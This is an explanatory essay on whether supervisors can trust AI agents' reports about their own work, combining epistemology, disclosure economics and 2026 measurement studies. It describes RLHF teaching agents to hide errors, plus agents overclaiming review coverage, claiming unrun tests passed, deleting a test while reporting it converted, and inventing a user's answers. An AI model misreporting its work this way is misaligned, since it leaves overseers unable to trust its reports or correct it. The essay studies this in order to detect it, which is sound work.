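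Titelbaum traces this idea back through Karl Popper to Francis Bacon, and illustrates it with a story. The King of England has heard an unreliable rumour that a visiting jester, Giacomo, is a ladies' man. He orders Giacomo to entertain the court with tales of his conquests, which must be true if the rumour is true and convincing inventions if it is not. Giacomo talks all evening about his conquests, and everything he says is true. The king still has no better reason to believe the rumour, because he would have heard such stories whether or not it was true. A supervisor who asks an agent to explain why its figures are accurate is in much the same position, because the request calls for a convincing explanation whether or not they are accurate.

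Vogel raised a difficulty for this rule. A person who checks whether they are conscious can only find that they are, yet nobody thinks this makes their knowledge of it defective. Titelbaum replies that such a person already had good grounds before checking, so they didn't need the check to supply them. The king did need to get his grounds from his evening's entertainment, which could not supply them.

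### If the reports happen to be right

*Reliabilists* hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable enough process, whether or not the believer can show that the process is reliable. On their view, Roxanne knows how full her tank is. A director with accurate agents would likewise know the settlement rate from reading the report, without checking it. Vogel meant his example as an objection to reliabilism, because the theory seems to let Roxanne learn that her gauge works without testing it.

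Alston was willing to accept something similar for perception. If people may believe their eyes without first proving them reliable, then the premises about goldfinches are justified, and so is the conclusion drawn from them. A circular argument can then justify the belief that a source is reliable, provided it is. Alston later stressed how little this offers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his remark that the same could be said of gazing into a crystal ball. If it is reliable, its record can be used to show that it is.

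Suppose one director's office settled 92% of its claims and another's settled 77%, but both directors have a report that gives 92% and a year of earlier reports that match. Reliabilists may well be right about what knowledge is, and they could say that the first director knows the settlement rate and the second does not. But neither director can tell which of the two they are. The first might sensibly raise the target to 95%. If the second does so, the agents may wear down even more claimants. To choose well, each director needs evidence that would differ between the two offices, which the agents' confirmation almost never would.

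### Circles that nobody can leave

Another reply, from Ernest Sosa and others, is that some circular reasoning is unavoidable. Alston called a source *basic* if any otherwise good argument for its reliability has to use premises from that source. He found it plausible that perception, memory and reasoning are all basic. If people could trust a source only after establishing its reliability by other means, they would need a second source to check the first and a third to check the second, and they would soon run out. James Van Cleve argues that the only alternative to scepticism is to accept some easy knowledge. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers would probably choose easy knowledge over scepticism.

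This is a good defence of trusting one's eyes but a poor defence of trusting a fuel gauge, because Roxanne can check the gauge by putting a dipstick in the tank. She still relies on perception to read the dipstick, but she no longer relies on the gauge she wanted to test. Barnett similarly thinks people may be able to trust their own faculties without first having grounds to think them reliable, but he denies this for external sources such as gauges and other people.

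An agent's reports clearly belong with the gauge. The director can check them by telephoning claimants or counting payments, and although these checks have their own weaknesses, they do not depend on the agents being right. In sole-source dependence, the reports come to resemble a basic source, because the facts about the claims office that the director would compare them with also come from the reports. But the insurer created that situation and could begin to change it with five phone calls, whereas nobody can check perception without perceiving.

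Alston also defended trust in perception on practical grounds, arguing that people cannot stop forming beliefs and could hardly replace the ways they form them. A supervisor may sometimes have a similar defense for relying on an agent, if every outside check would take too long or cost more than the work is worth. That could be a good reason to act on the report, but it does not make the report more likely to be true, so the director should believe it no more firmly than before.

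### A year of reports that agree

A director might also point out that the totals in a year of reports add up and that no month contradicts another. *Coherentists* think beliefs are justified by how well they support one another, and most people would find coherent reports more convincing than muddled ones. Reid, who would not take a man's word for his own honesty, put great weight on agreement between witnesses. But in the passage reprinted as *Thomas Reid on Induction and Hume's Skepticism*, he meant witnesses who could not have agreed on their story beforehand.

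The coherence of the agents' reports is some evidence that they are accurate. If the agents made up their figures at random, the totals would soon stop adding up, and the April report's account of March would contradict the March report. Cohen grants the same point in an example where he tests his colour vision. Someone holds up coloured cards, and he judges the colour of each without being told whether he is right. If the colours seemed to keep changing, he would have reason to worry, so their stability is some evidence that his vision works. But if red things always looked green to him, he would judge every red card to be green and notice nothing wrong.

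Coherence is therefore better at ruling out random error than systematic error. The error in the claims office is systematic. Anyone who counts withdrawals as settlements every month will still produce totals that add up, so checking a longer run of reports for coherence will not reveal the error.

Agents that can read their own earlier reports can also easily stay consistent by copying them. Kyle's invented Stanford degree stayed consistent in this way at HurumoAI. This consistency does not rule out random invention either, since a figure that an agent made up once will stay the same each time the agent copies it.

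### Contradictions and admissions

Disagreement among the reports is more informative than agreement. If April's table put March at 88% when March's own report had given 92%, the director would know without calling anyone that at least one figure was wrong, but not which one or whether both were.

The director can make contradictions more likely to surface by asking questions whose answers should be consistent, without giving the agents a chance to reconcile them. For example, the director could ask one agent how many claims the office settled, and ask another, which cannot see the first answer, how many payments and refusals the office sent out. Answers of 9,200 and 7,700 would reveal a contradiction.

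An agent may also admit to a fault when asked. Barnett explains why such an admission can deserve more belief than an assurance. He imagines an island where knights always answer correctly and fools answer at random. A visitor asks an islander, who is equally likely to be either, "Are you a knight?" A knight will say yes, and a fool will say yes half the time, so a yes raises the probability that the islander is a knight from ½ to ⅔. A no proves that he is a fool, because a knight would never say no.

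The yes has some value here only because fools often say no. Barnett then adds a third possibility, that the source is wrong every time, like the knaves on another of his islands. If the islander is equally likely to be a knight, a fool or a knave, a yes raises the probabilities of a knight and of a knave equally, from ⅓ to 0.4. The visitor should still expect the islander's next answer to be right half the time, just as before the yes. An AI agent that nearly always vouches for its own work is more like a knave than a fool in this respect, since its yes does little to distinguish it from a reliable agent.

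An agent's admissions need the same scrutiny as its confirmations. Ash withdrew the invented update about Sloth Surf only after Evan Ratliff objected. If an agent apologised and backed down whenever a supervisor complained, it would withdraw true reports as readily as false ones, and its apologies would be no better evidence than its assurances. A question that does not reveal what the supervisor suspects is therefore likely to be more useful than an accusation.

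The director could ask, for example, how many of the 9,200 closed files ended as withdrawn. If the agents answered 1,500, the director could work out the 77% without outside help and would have fairly good reason to believe it, since agents trying to protect the 92% figure would be unlikely to give that number. If the agents answered that none had, the director would know little more than before.

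## Why reports lean: selection, interest and training for approval

Counting withdrawals as settlements always makes the claims office look better. Economists have long studied how a reporter's interests lead to one-sided errors like this, even when the reporter says nothing false. More recent work on AI shows that training can have a similar effect on a system with no interests of its own.

### What a sceptical reader can infer from silence

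Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analysed a salesman who knows several facts about a product and earns more commission the more the buyer buys. He may show or hide any of the facts but cannot misstate them, perhaps because a demonstration would expose him. Milgrom proved that under certain conditions the salesman will disclose everything that matters to the buyer, including the unfavourable facts.

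Economists call the argument *unravelling*. Suppose that the true settlement rate in any month is equally likely to be 95%, 85%, 75%, 65% or 55%. The agents gain if the director believes it is high, and they may either report the exact rate or leave it out. If the director took a missing figure to mean an average month, 75%, the agents would do better to report 95% and 85%. The director would then have to assume that a missing figure was one of the bottom three rates, which average 65%, so the agents would do better to report 75% as well. The remaining two rates average 60%, so the agents would also do better to report 65%. They would therefore leave out the figure only when it was 55%, and the director could infer the rate from its absence.

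The same inference applies to vague statements. If the salesman tells Milgrom's buyer that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer may infer that the product does not exceed the standard by much. A director who reads that the office settled "more than 70%" of its claims should likewise assume the figure is closer to 71% than to 90%.

The formal proof is shorter. The salesman can always show everything, so he will show less only if that leaves the buyer's estimate at least as high as full disclosure would. The estimate is therefore never too low. But a buyer who understands how the salesman chooses what to show will be right on average, so the estimate can never be too high either, because there would be no underestimates to offset it.

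Milgrom returned to the subject with John Roberts in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). The argument suggests that a reader who depends on a biased source can get at the truth by treating every silence as bad news, but only if the reader knows what the source could have reported. Milgrom points out that his buyer can, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

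The claims director cannot verify which facts the agents have. The report omits the case software's "withdrawn" category. Someone who knew the category existed would notice, but a director who learned what the office records from the agents' own reports would not. The director also cannot tell whether the agents left a figure out or never collected it. Milgrom suggested studying a salesman whose buyer cannot verify which facts he has, but did not pursue the idea.

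The director could recover part of the benefit by drawing up a form in advance with a line for withdrawals. If the agents left that line blank, the director would notice and could assume the worst. This works only for categories the director thinks of, and only if the agents fill in the form truthfully. The salesman in Milgrom's model cannot lie, but Ash at HurumoAI reported user tests that never took place.

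### The best five figures out of twenty

Even a willing reporter has to select, because the director will not read 10,000 files. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the salesman's facts. He found an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour that neither side gains by changing alone, in which the salesman always shows the most favourable facts. The buyer expects this and assumes that each fact left out is no better than the worst one shown.

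A summary from an interested reporter would work in much the same way, and how much it proves depends on how many figures the reporter had to choose from. Suppose the director thinks the office is equally likely to be healthy or in trouble. Each measure of performance comes out well with probability 0.7 in a healthy office and 0.3 in a troubled one, independently of the others. The agents report five measures, all good.

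If the agents took only five measures, a healthy office is about 69 times as likely as a troubled one to produce this report (0.7⁵ against 0.3⁵). The director's confidence that the office is healthy should rise from 50% to nearly 99%. If they took twenty and reported the best five, a healthy office would almost always have five good ones to report, and a troubled office would have them about 76% of the time. The report is then only 1.3 times as likely from a healthy office, and the director's confidence should rise to about 57%.

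The report could be word for word the same in both cases, and every figure in it could be true. A director who does not know how many measures the agents took cannot choose between 99% and 57%. Twenty is also a modest number, because software that has the case files can easily calculate hundreds of measures.

### Good news half the time

A reader who knows all about the selection can still do what the reporter wants. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, imagine a prosecutor who gains only from convictions and a judge who wants only to decide correctly. The prosecutor chooses which investigation to carry out and must report its result honestly. The judge knows which investigation the prosecutor chose, and why. The prosecutor can get a rational judge to convict 60% of defendants when both know that only 30% are guilty.

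The same example applies to the claims office. Suppose the agents run a pilot project that goes well in 30% of months. Each month the director continues it if the chance that it is going well is at least 50%, and otherwise stops it. The agents gain whenever it continues. Without any report the director would always stop the project, because the chance would be only 30%. If the report always revealed the truth, the project would continue in the 30% of months when it was going well.

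The agents can do better by writing "going well" in every good month and in three sevenths of the bad ones. In 100 months, that makes 30 true reports of success and 30 false ones. A director who reads "going well" therefore knows it has a 50% chance of being true, which is just enough for the director to continue, so the project continues in 60 of the 100 months.

The agents can achieve this without lying. If files closed on time in every good month and in three of every seven bad months, the agents could define "going well" as closing files on time and report the result faithfully each time. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the similar examples of a school choosing to award coarse grades and an agency choosing how to score hospitals.

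Bayes' theorem limits what the agents can do, because a rational reader's beliefs must average out to their initial estimate. The director puts the chance of a good month at 50% in 60 months and 0% in the other 40, which averages to 30%. But the director's decision depends only on whether the belief reaches 50%, so the agents gain by never pushing it higher than that and by never writing "not going well" about a good month. The director can therefore be certain that a month reported as "not going well" was bad, and is only just persuaded by a favorable report.

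The reports are worth little to the director. A director who stopped the project every month without reading anything would be right in 70 months out of 100. A director who follows the reports is right in all 40 months when they stop the project and in half of the 60 when they continue it, which is also 70 in total. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the director has gained nothing by reading the reports, while the agents have kept the project going for 60 months.

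The director in this example knows that half of the favourable reports are false, and continues the project because a 50% chance that it is going well is good enough. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that no other way of communicating, including lying, would get the prosecutor more convictions. So if a rational director knows that the project goes well in 30% of months, the agents can get it continued in at most 60% of months.

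That limit depends on the director knowing the 30%. In the model, both sides start with the same estimate, and the reader sees how the other side produces its evidence. In sole-source dependence, the director would have had to learn both from the agents.

A director who took the initial estimate from past reports would find "going well" in 60% of them. If they believed those reports, they would start from 60% and continue the project every month, even without a new report. A much smaller error would also matter. If the director's estimate rose only from 30% to 40%, the agents could write "going well" in two thirds of the bad months, and a favourable report would still leave the director's belief at 50%. The project would continue in about 77 months out of 100, and only 39% of the favourable reports would be true. Alonso and Câmara (2016) study persuasion between parties who start from different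 beliefs. At the claims office, the agents' earlier reports could have created that difference.

The director might also be wrong about how the agents produce the reports. If the director thinks the agents write "going well" only in good months, each favourable report will make the director certain that the month was good.

### Advisers who want nearly the same thing

The prosecutor wants convictions regardless of guilt. An AI agent's aims may be much closer to its supervisor's, but its advice may still be biased. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) describes an adviser who knows how good several projects are and shares the decision-maker's preferences, except that the adviser gives no weight to what the decision-maker would gain by rejecting all of the projects. When rejecting them all is moderately attractive to the decision-maker, the adviser leans towards projects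 that look better, even when both sides would be better off with another one.

At the claims office, for example, the agents might have evidence that rewriting a confusing form would help most. If the director would probably dismiss this as trivial and do nothing, the agents might instead recommend a less useful but more substantial-sounding fraud filter. Aligning the agents' preferences more closely with the director's might not make the reports more informative either, since Kamenica and Gentzkow find that closer alignment can reduce how much the sender of information reveals.

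### Training on what people can see

An AI agent may have no stake in whether a project continues, but its developer has probably given it some *training for approval*, which means adjusting a model towards outputs that human or automated judges rate highly. The best-known method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare two of a model's outputs and choose the one they prefer. The developer trains a second model to predict these choices, then adjusts the first model to produce outputs that the second scores highly.

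Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out in *When Your AIs Deceive You* what this method produces when people see only part of what happened. In their main example, an agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics chips. The judge sees only a log of messages, and the agent can add an instruction to its command to discard error messages. If CUDA then fails to install, the log shows only that the driver installation succeeded, exactly as it would if the agent had stopped after the driver.

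Lang and colleagues score each outcome by how good it really is for the judge, and call this score the *return*. A failed installation lowers the return by five points, and hiding the failure lowers it by a further penalty, r. The table uses an illustrative penalty of five points and assumes the judge thinks there is a 30% chance that a failure has been hidden when the log doesn't mention CUDA.

| What happened | True return | Return as it looks to the judge |
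|---|---|---|
| Driver and CUDA both installed | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed and the log shows the error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed and the agent hid the error | −9 | −2 |
| The agent stopped after the driver | 1 | −2 |

The judge can't tell the last two outcomes apart and can only average them, which gives 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−9) = −2. A hidden failure is the worst outcome in the table, but it looks better to the judge than a failure the agent admits.

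If CUDA installs successfully half the time, an agent that shows its errors has an average return of 3.5, and the judge sees it as earning 3.5. An agent that hides them has an average return of 1 but appears to earn 4.5, so training on the judge's choices favours hiding. A hidden failure looks better than an admitted one whenever the judge's suspicion is below 5/(5 + r), where r is the penalty. This threshold is 50% for a penalty of five points and 20% for a penalty of twenty. When Lang and colleagues trained agents on the choices of a simulated judge, the agents began to install CUDA openly at exactly this threshold.

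OpenAI described a real case of this kind in 2017. It had trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects, using the judgments of people who watched videos of it. The hand sometimes moved between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to grasp the object.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A judge who sees only part of the work will generally overestimate some outcomes and underestimate others. Lang and colleagues use these two errors to define two ways training can go wrong. They compare the trained agent with one that achieves the best true return.

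*Deceptive inflation* means that the trained agent increases the judge's average overestimate and looks better to the judge as a result. The agent that hides its errors does this. Here "deceptive" describes the effect on the judge's beliefs, whether or not the agent intends it.

In *overjustification*, the trained agent reduces the judge's average underestimate but achieves a lower true return. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who meets with an adviser for an hour a week. The student could describe last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest of the hour to plan. If the student spends the whole hour on last week's work, the adviser learns more about it but has no time to help with what comes next.

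They then prove a theorem about the agents that look best to the judge. If such an agent is not truly the best, and the truly best agent does not look best, the agent that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is simple arithmetic, since on average

return as it looks = true return + overestimate − underestimate.

The agent that looks best has a higher apparent return than the truly best agent but a lower true return, so its apparent return minus its true return is larger. This requires the judge to overestimate it more than the truly best agent, which is called deceptive inflation, or to underestimate it less, which is called overjustification.

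Making the judge more suspicious does not necessarily solve the problem. Suppose CUDA would install successfully only 20% of the time, so the agent should stop after the driver. A judge who is 60% sure that a quiet log conceals a failure will value stopping at −5, when its true value is 1. Trying to install CUDA openly returns −1 on average, and the judge values it at −1. The trained agent will therefore attempt the installation when it should have stopped, because the judge rates the attempt higher. In the same way, a claims office might get pages of justification for every routine payment.

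A judge who takes silence as a sign of success can also train an agent to skip work without reporting it. In another example from Lang and colleagues, the agent has to install Python and then NumPy, a package for numerical work, and the log shows no message when NumPy installs successfully. Suppose the installation works 90% of the time, and the agent can give up one point to produce a long log that proves it. If the judge is more than 70% confident that the missing message means success, the agent that the judge rates highest skips NumPy altogether. Below 70%, it produces the long log, which the judge would rather not read.

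### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies to an idealised version of RLHF, with unlimited comparisons, perfect optimisation, and logs that are always the same for the same events. It also assumes that judges choose between two pieces of work according to a standard formula, under which a larger apparent advantage makes a piece more likely to be chosen. Real judges are less orderly, and Lang and colleagues expect practical problems to be at least as bad. But the theorem does not show how large the effect is, or that every agent trained this way will have it. There may be no problem if an agent that looks best is also the best.

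The result also depends on judges not knowing exactly how the agent behaves. If they knew this and reasoned perfectly, they would be right on average even without watching. The same kind of knowledge protected Milgrom's buyer, who understood how the salesman chose what to show. Judges can hardly have this knowledge during training, because training keeps changing the agent.

Lang and colleagues also tested a partial remedy: giving the training algorithm information about what the judge could see and would believe. In three of four simulated cases, this led to the best behaviour when ordinary training did not. But it requires knowing the judge's beliefs, and sometimes the judge's choices contain too little information to work out what the judge values. For example, a successful CUDA installation looks the same whether or not the agent had arranged to discard errors, so no number of comparisons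 can show how the judge would value each case.

They explicitly set aside the case where the AI tells people the outcome of its own work, such as a system that manages someone's savings and falsely assures them that the savings are growing. In their model the computer writes the log, and the agent has to do something to the computer to hide an error. The claims agents write the report themselves, so they can hide the withdrawals by not mentioning them. The theorem as it stands therefore does not cover sole-source dependence, but the two definitions still make sense there, and it is hard to see why the problem would be milder.

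The people whose approval shapes an agent are usually not the people who later depend on it. If training has rewarded the agents for clean summaries, even a sceptical director will receive clean summaries. Reports probably lean less in work that the people rating it can check directly, such as code, than in work like handling claims.

### An experiment with hurried judges

The theory predicts that training will teach models to exploit what their judges miss. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which Lang and colleagues cite, reports an experiment that supports this. The judges had three to ten minutes to decide whether a model was right. Some judged its answers to questions about a long passage, and others judged its programs.

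After RLHF, the models convinced the judges more often but were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that judges accepted as correct rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone, but on the reading questions they had learned to support wrong answers with invented or selective evidence. Some of their programs were faulty but passed the tests the judges wrote.

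These models were far weaker than the agents of 2026, and the judges assessed single answers rather than weeks of work, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. But the cause is still relevant, because the judges' limited time made it easier to reward convincing answers than correct ones, and long tasks give judges even more to miss. How often today's agents misreport their work has to be measured separately.

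An AI system might also deceive people deliberately in pursuit of some goal of its own, but a one-sided report does not require this.

### Subordinates who report the boss's opinion

Besides leaning towards good news, reports can lean towards whatever the supervisor already believes, even if the supervisor is gloomy. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed how this can arise from a firm's ordinary efforts to make people work hard.

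*Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, explains the basic model. A boss wants to know some number and has a rough estimate of it. An employee can find a better estimate with effort, which the boss wants to encourage. If these two estimates are all anyone will ever learn about the number, the boss can judge the employee's answer only by how close it comes to the boss's own.

This arrangement works well as long as the employee does not know what the boss thinks. The boss is also trying to estimate the truth, so the employee's best guess at the boss's estimate is their own best estimate of the truth. Once the employee has some idea of the boss's opinion, however, they can score better by moving their report towards it.

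Suppose the director expects a settlement rate of 91%, and the agents have good evidence that it is 77%. A truthful report would look 14 points wrong to the director. If the agents go halfway towards the director's opinion, they report 84%. The director, who thinks this is a separate estimate, might average it with their own and arrive at 87.5%. This gives their own opinion three quarters of the weight, when they meant to give it half. If the agents simply reported 91%, the director might mistake their own repeated opinion for confirmation.

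A director who knew how far the agents had moved could correct for it. If they knew that 84% was halfway between their own 91% and the figure the agents' evidence supported, they could work back to 77%. But supervisors seldom know how much a subordinate has guessed about their views or adjusted to them.

Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay so that its workers have reason to be honest. He also expects the urge to conform to make decisions more centralised. In reply, Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, show that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and honesty. This implies that subordinates echo their supervisor's views because of how the firm rewards them, and that the firm can avoid this while still asking them for information.

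Training for approval could have much the same effect on AI agents. If judges tend to prefer answers that agree with them, a model trained on their choices will learn to agree. AI researchers call this *sycophancy*. Because it comes from training, the developer is much better placed to fix it than the director, who did not design the rewards and may not know what they were.

Neutral questions help here too, since they give the agents no opinion to copy. But the agents also have the goal of settling 90% within five days, and the director cannot hide it from them because they are supposed to meet it.

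## What AI agents' reports leave out and get wrong

Supervisors who accept that reports lean towards good news still need to know how often those reports mislead. In 2026 several research groups measured this, mostly by comparing what agents reported with what the surrounding software recorded. The rates they found range from under 2% to about 80%, mainly because the groups counted different things. Nearly all of them studied coding agents, which leave a trace of every command and whose users sometimes publish those traces.

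### Plans, logs and final reports

A coding agent's session often leaves three records: a plan the agent writes beforehand, the software's log of each *tool call* (a step such as reading a file, editing it or running a command), and a report the agent writes afterwards. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these records in 5,851 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of logs that developers share from their own work.

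The first measure, *omission*, is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to. It averaged 90.6%, so the reports mentioned about one action in eleven on average.

The omission figure sounds worse than it is, because the method matched each claim to at most one action. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. A report with four claims could therefore cover at most 7% of 59 actions, however good a summary it was. A supervisor doesn't need a list of every file the agent opened, but does need the report to include what matters most, and the omission figure doesn't measure whether it does.

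The second measure, *recoverability*, has a similar limitation. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich gave a language model only the report and asked it to list the kinds of action the agent had taken, such as reading, writing or running commands. They scored the list against the log with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a list includes most of the right items and few wrong ones. The average was 0.20. But a list of four correct actions out of 59 would score only 0.13, so a low F1 mostly reflects how short the reports are. Still, a supervisor will seldom be able to work out from the report how the agent reached a result.

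Omissions in an agent's report are only a weak sign that the developer will later change or remove the agent's code. The omission rate was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where that happened.

The third measure, *repair*, compares how closely the report resembles the plan with how closely it resembles the log. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but reads it, edits it twice and stops. If it reports that it read, edited and tested, all three reported steps match the plan in order, but only two match the log. The repair score is 1 − ⅔ = ⅓, and a positive score means that the report is closer to the plan than to the log.

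In the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median score was zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. Agents that followed their plans wrote reports that tracked what they did, but the score rose as actions departed from the plan (correlation 0.55), meaning that reports drifted back towards it. This is a problem for a supervisor who approved the plan, because reports lean most towards that plan when the agent has done something else.

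A high repair score does not prove that a report is false, because an agent might describe its work in the planned order to make the report easier to follow. The measure is also coarse, since it sorts everything into six kinds of action and most reports make only a few claims.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how many claims were true, but their method failed validation. They had a language model decide whether the log supported each claim that simple text matching could not settle. In a sample of 99 of these claims, the model accepted 67% and a human reader accepted 36%. The two agreed little more often than they would by chance, so the researchers draw no conclusion from the model's verdicts. The human reader's 36% is not an overall accuracy rate, because the sample left out the claims that were easiest to match.

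The individual claims are still informative. In the table, "PR" stands for pull request, a proposal to merge changes into shared code.

| What the agent reported | What the log contains | Human verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "All tests pass." | Twelve steps of reading files and running commands, where every command searched the test files and none ran a test | Unsupported |
| "Created PR #117." | Commands that looked up the results of an automated build, but none that created a pull request | Unsupported |
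| "Posted PR review comment on PR #22." | One command that posted the comment | Supported |

The tests in the first row might well have passed if anyone had run them. But the agent had no evidence of this, and a reader of the report would assume it had some.

### Reviews that agents did not finish

*Overclaiming* means reporting work that the agent's own transcript shows it did not do. The definition does not require guessing the agent's intent or judging the quality of its work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for overclaiming called OverclaimBench.

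Each of its five tasks gives an agent a large collection of files to review and asks for a one-page brief. Three collections contain code or technical configuration, one contains mathematical proofs, and one is a software team's list of pending work. The instructions ask the agent to report how it scoped its review. Smyth and colleagues ran 12 models 20 times on each task, but one model refused three tasks, leaving 1,140 runs. Each proprietary model could take in any of the collections whole, so lack of room did not force those models to skip files.

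Smyth and colleagues counted a file as *touched* if the agent's tools returned at least one distinctive line from it, meaning a line that appears in no other file. This rule is lenient, because an agent that searched for a word and saw one matching line from a 300-line file would get credit for the whole file. Even so, 67.9% of runs left at least one file untouched. Only 19.3% read every distinctive line.

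An AI judge then compared the agents' briefs and final messages with the list of untouched files. In the 774 incomplete reviews, agents falsely claimed full coverage in 409, did not mention the gap in 213 and admitted it in 152. Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups, 80.4% of the incomplete reviews, misleading. The misleading share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

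A supervisor does not know in advance which reviews are incomplete, so the share of complete reviews among those that admitted no gap may be more useful to them. Of these 988 reviews, only 366 (37%) came from agents that had touched every file and the other 622 were misleading, so a supervisor who assumed that a review without a warning was complete would usually have been wrong.

The gaps mattered because Smyth and colleagues had planted one to four defects in each collection, such as a backup job that failed while reporting success. Runs that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for runs that touched every file. Some of this difference may come from the mix of tasks, since some defects were harder to find than others. But agents reported a defect 83% of the time when they had seen all the relevant lines and only 2% of the time when they had not.

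The agents that admitted they had not checked every file did worst, missing 77% of the defects. Their admissions did not mean they had worked carefully, but readers could see from them that someone still had to check the remaining files.

An agent can open a file without properly checking its contents. In a separate trial, Smyth and colleagues asked a model to sign off a single faulty proof. In some runs, the model approved the proof after restating the faulty step in its correct form, apparently without noticing the change, and reported that it had checked the argument line by line. A log could not have exposed this error, because it would have shown that the agent opened the right file.

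### What happens when agents delegate

An agent can divide a long review among *subagents*, which are other agents that it starts and assigns parts of the job. Smyth and colleagues tested this with six models in another 1,200 runs, requiring subagents in half the runs and prohibiting them in the rest.

| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
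| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Delegation led to fewer misleading reports, although the last row may suggest otherwise. They fell from about 276 to about 183 because far fewer reviews were incomplete. Admissions fell by a larger proportion, from about 66 to about 12. A supervisor is therefore better off with subagents on the whole, but less likely to get a warning when something is missing.

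One possible reason is that the main agent relies on its subagents' reports just as the supervisor relies on the main agent's. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic has acknowledged that its model Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. The experiment did not test this explanation.

The OverclaimBench rates should not be applied to all agents' work. Smyth and colleagues made the collections large and scattered the evidence across files partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce overclaiming. They also developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between models. The results show how agents in mid-2026 handled long, tedious reviews, a kind of work people are keen to delegate.

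### How often ordinary reports are wrong

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how often an everyday report contains an error. The researchers took a random sample of SWE-chat sessions, chose one report from each and compared its claims with the earlier records. Of 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support, and 57 contained three or more such claims. The true share could be higher, because the researchers left a claim unresolved when the surviving records weren't enough to check it.

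To study the kinds of error, Yang and colleagues used a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then withdrawn or corrected. About 69% overstated what the agent had achieved. These errors often accompanied real work:

- One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded the work to the wrong place, so the pull request that the user wanted to update had not changed.
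- Another uploaded a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The health check was genuine, but it had tested the previous version.
- A third added four items to a list of six and reported a total of 14.

The 92% figure at the invented claims office has the same form as the first two.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the AI research organisation Transluce, gives a much lower figure. It covers about 8,600 sessions, some from SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own staff. An AI judge found severe overselling of success in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's. Misreporting counted as severe if it was flagrant or if the agent's actions had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into live use.

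In one of Zhang's examples, an agent could not convert a test to a new format, so it deleted the test and reported that the tests had been converted. Another agent was supposed to interview its user about a project and record the answers for later agents to follow. The tool for asking questions was broken and returned sixteen empty replies. The agent made up an answer to each question and recorded them as the user's decisions. The user found out because they could not remember being asked anything.

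Zhang designed the judging to avoid false accusations in severe cases, with a second model arguing the agent's side, so the 1.8% figure is probably more reliable as a minimum than as an estimate of everything that went wrong. Silent omissions were also harder to detect than false statements, because the judge had to check the whole transcript to establish that something was missing.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 sessions, including many from SWE-chat, for moments when a developer corrected or objected to an agent. They found 16,118 such episodes, of which 22.6% (about 3,640) involved an agent misreporting its own work. That is about 18 for every 100 sessions, although a single session can contain several.

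Developers who believed a false report would not have complained about it, so this method misses the errors that misled them most. Agents corrected themselves without prompting in only 3% of the episodes with a visible resolution.

Tang and colleagues also found that misreporting made up a growing share of complaints between February 2025 and April 2026. The overall rate of problems fell over the same period, so misreporting did not necessarily become more common. Part of the growth in its share may come from a change in the tools people used. Misreporting made up more of the complaints about command-line agents than about agents built into code editors, and command-line sessions came later in the data. The share rose for each type of agent, but neither increase was statistically significant.

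### Why the rates differ

| Study | What it counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | Severe overselling | SWE-chat sessions | 1.8% |
| Tang and colleagues | Misreporting of the agent's own work | Episodes in which a developer objected | 22.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | At least one false or unsupported claim | Sampled work reports | 37.2% |
| Smyth and colleagues | False claims of full coverage, or silence about a gap | All reviews | 54.6% |
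| Smyth and colleagues | The same | Incomplete reviews only | 80.4% |

Zhang's 1.8% and Yang and colleagues' 37.2% come from the same collection, so the gap probably has more to do with their definitions than with the agents. Yang and colleagues would count a report that gave 14 items instead of ten, but that error is hardly severe. A company considering whether to let agents release code without review might start with Zhang's rate. Somebody about to act on a single report should assume a rate closer to 37% and check the claim that the decision depends on.

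The last two rows describe the same set of runs. The 80.4% figure covers only the runs in which the agent had something to admit, while the 54.6% figure is the share of all runs in which the reader received a misleading report. Both are high because the tasks gave agents many opportunities to skip files, whereas many ordinary sessions are short and easy to report accurately.

### Notes that agents write for other agents

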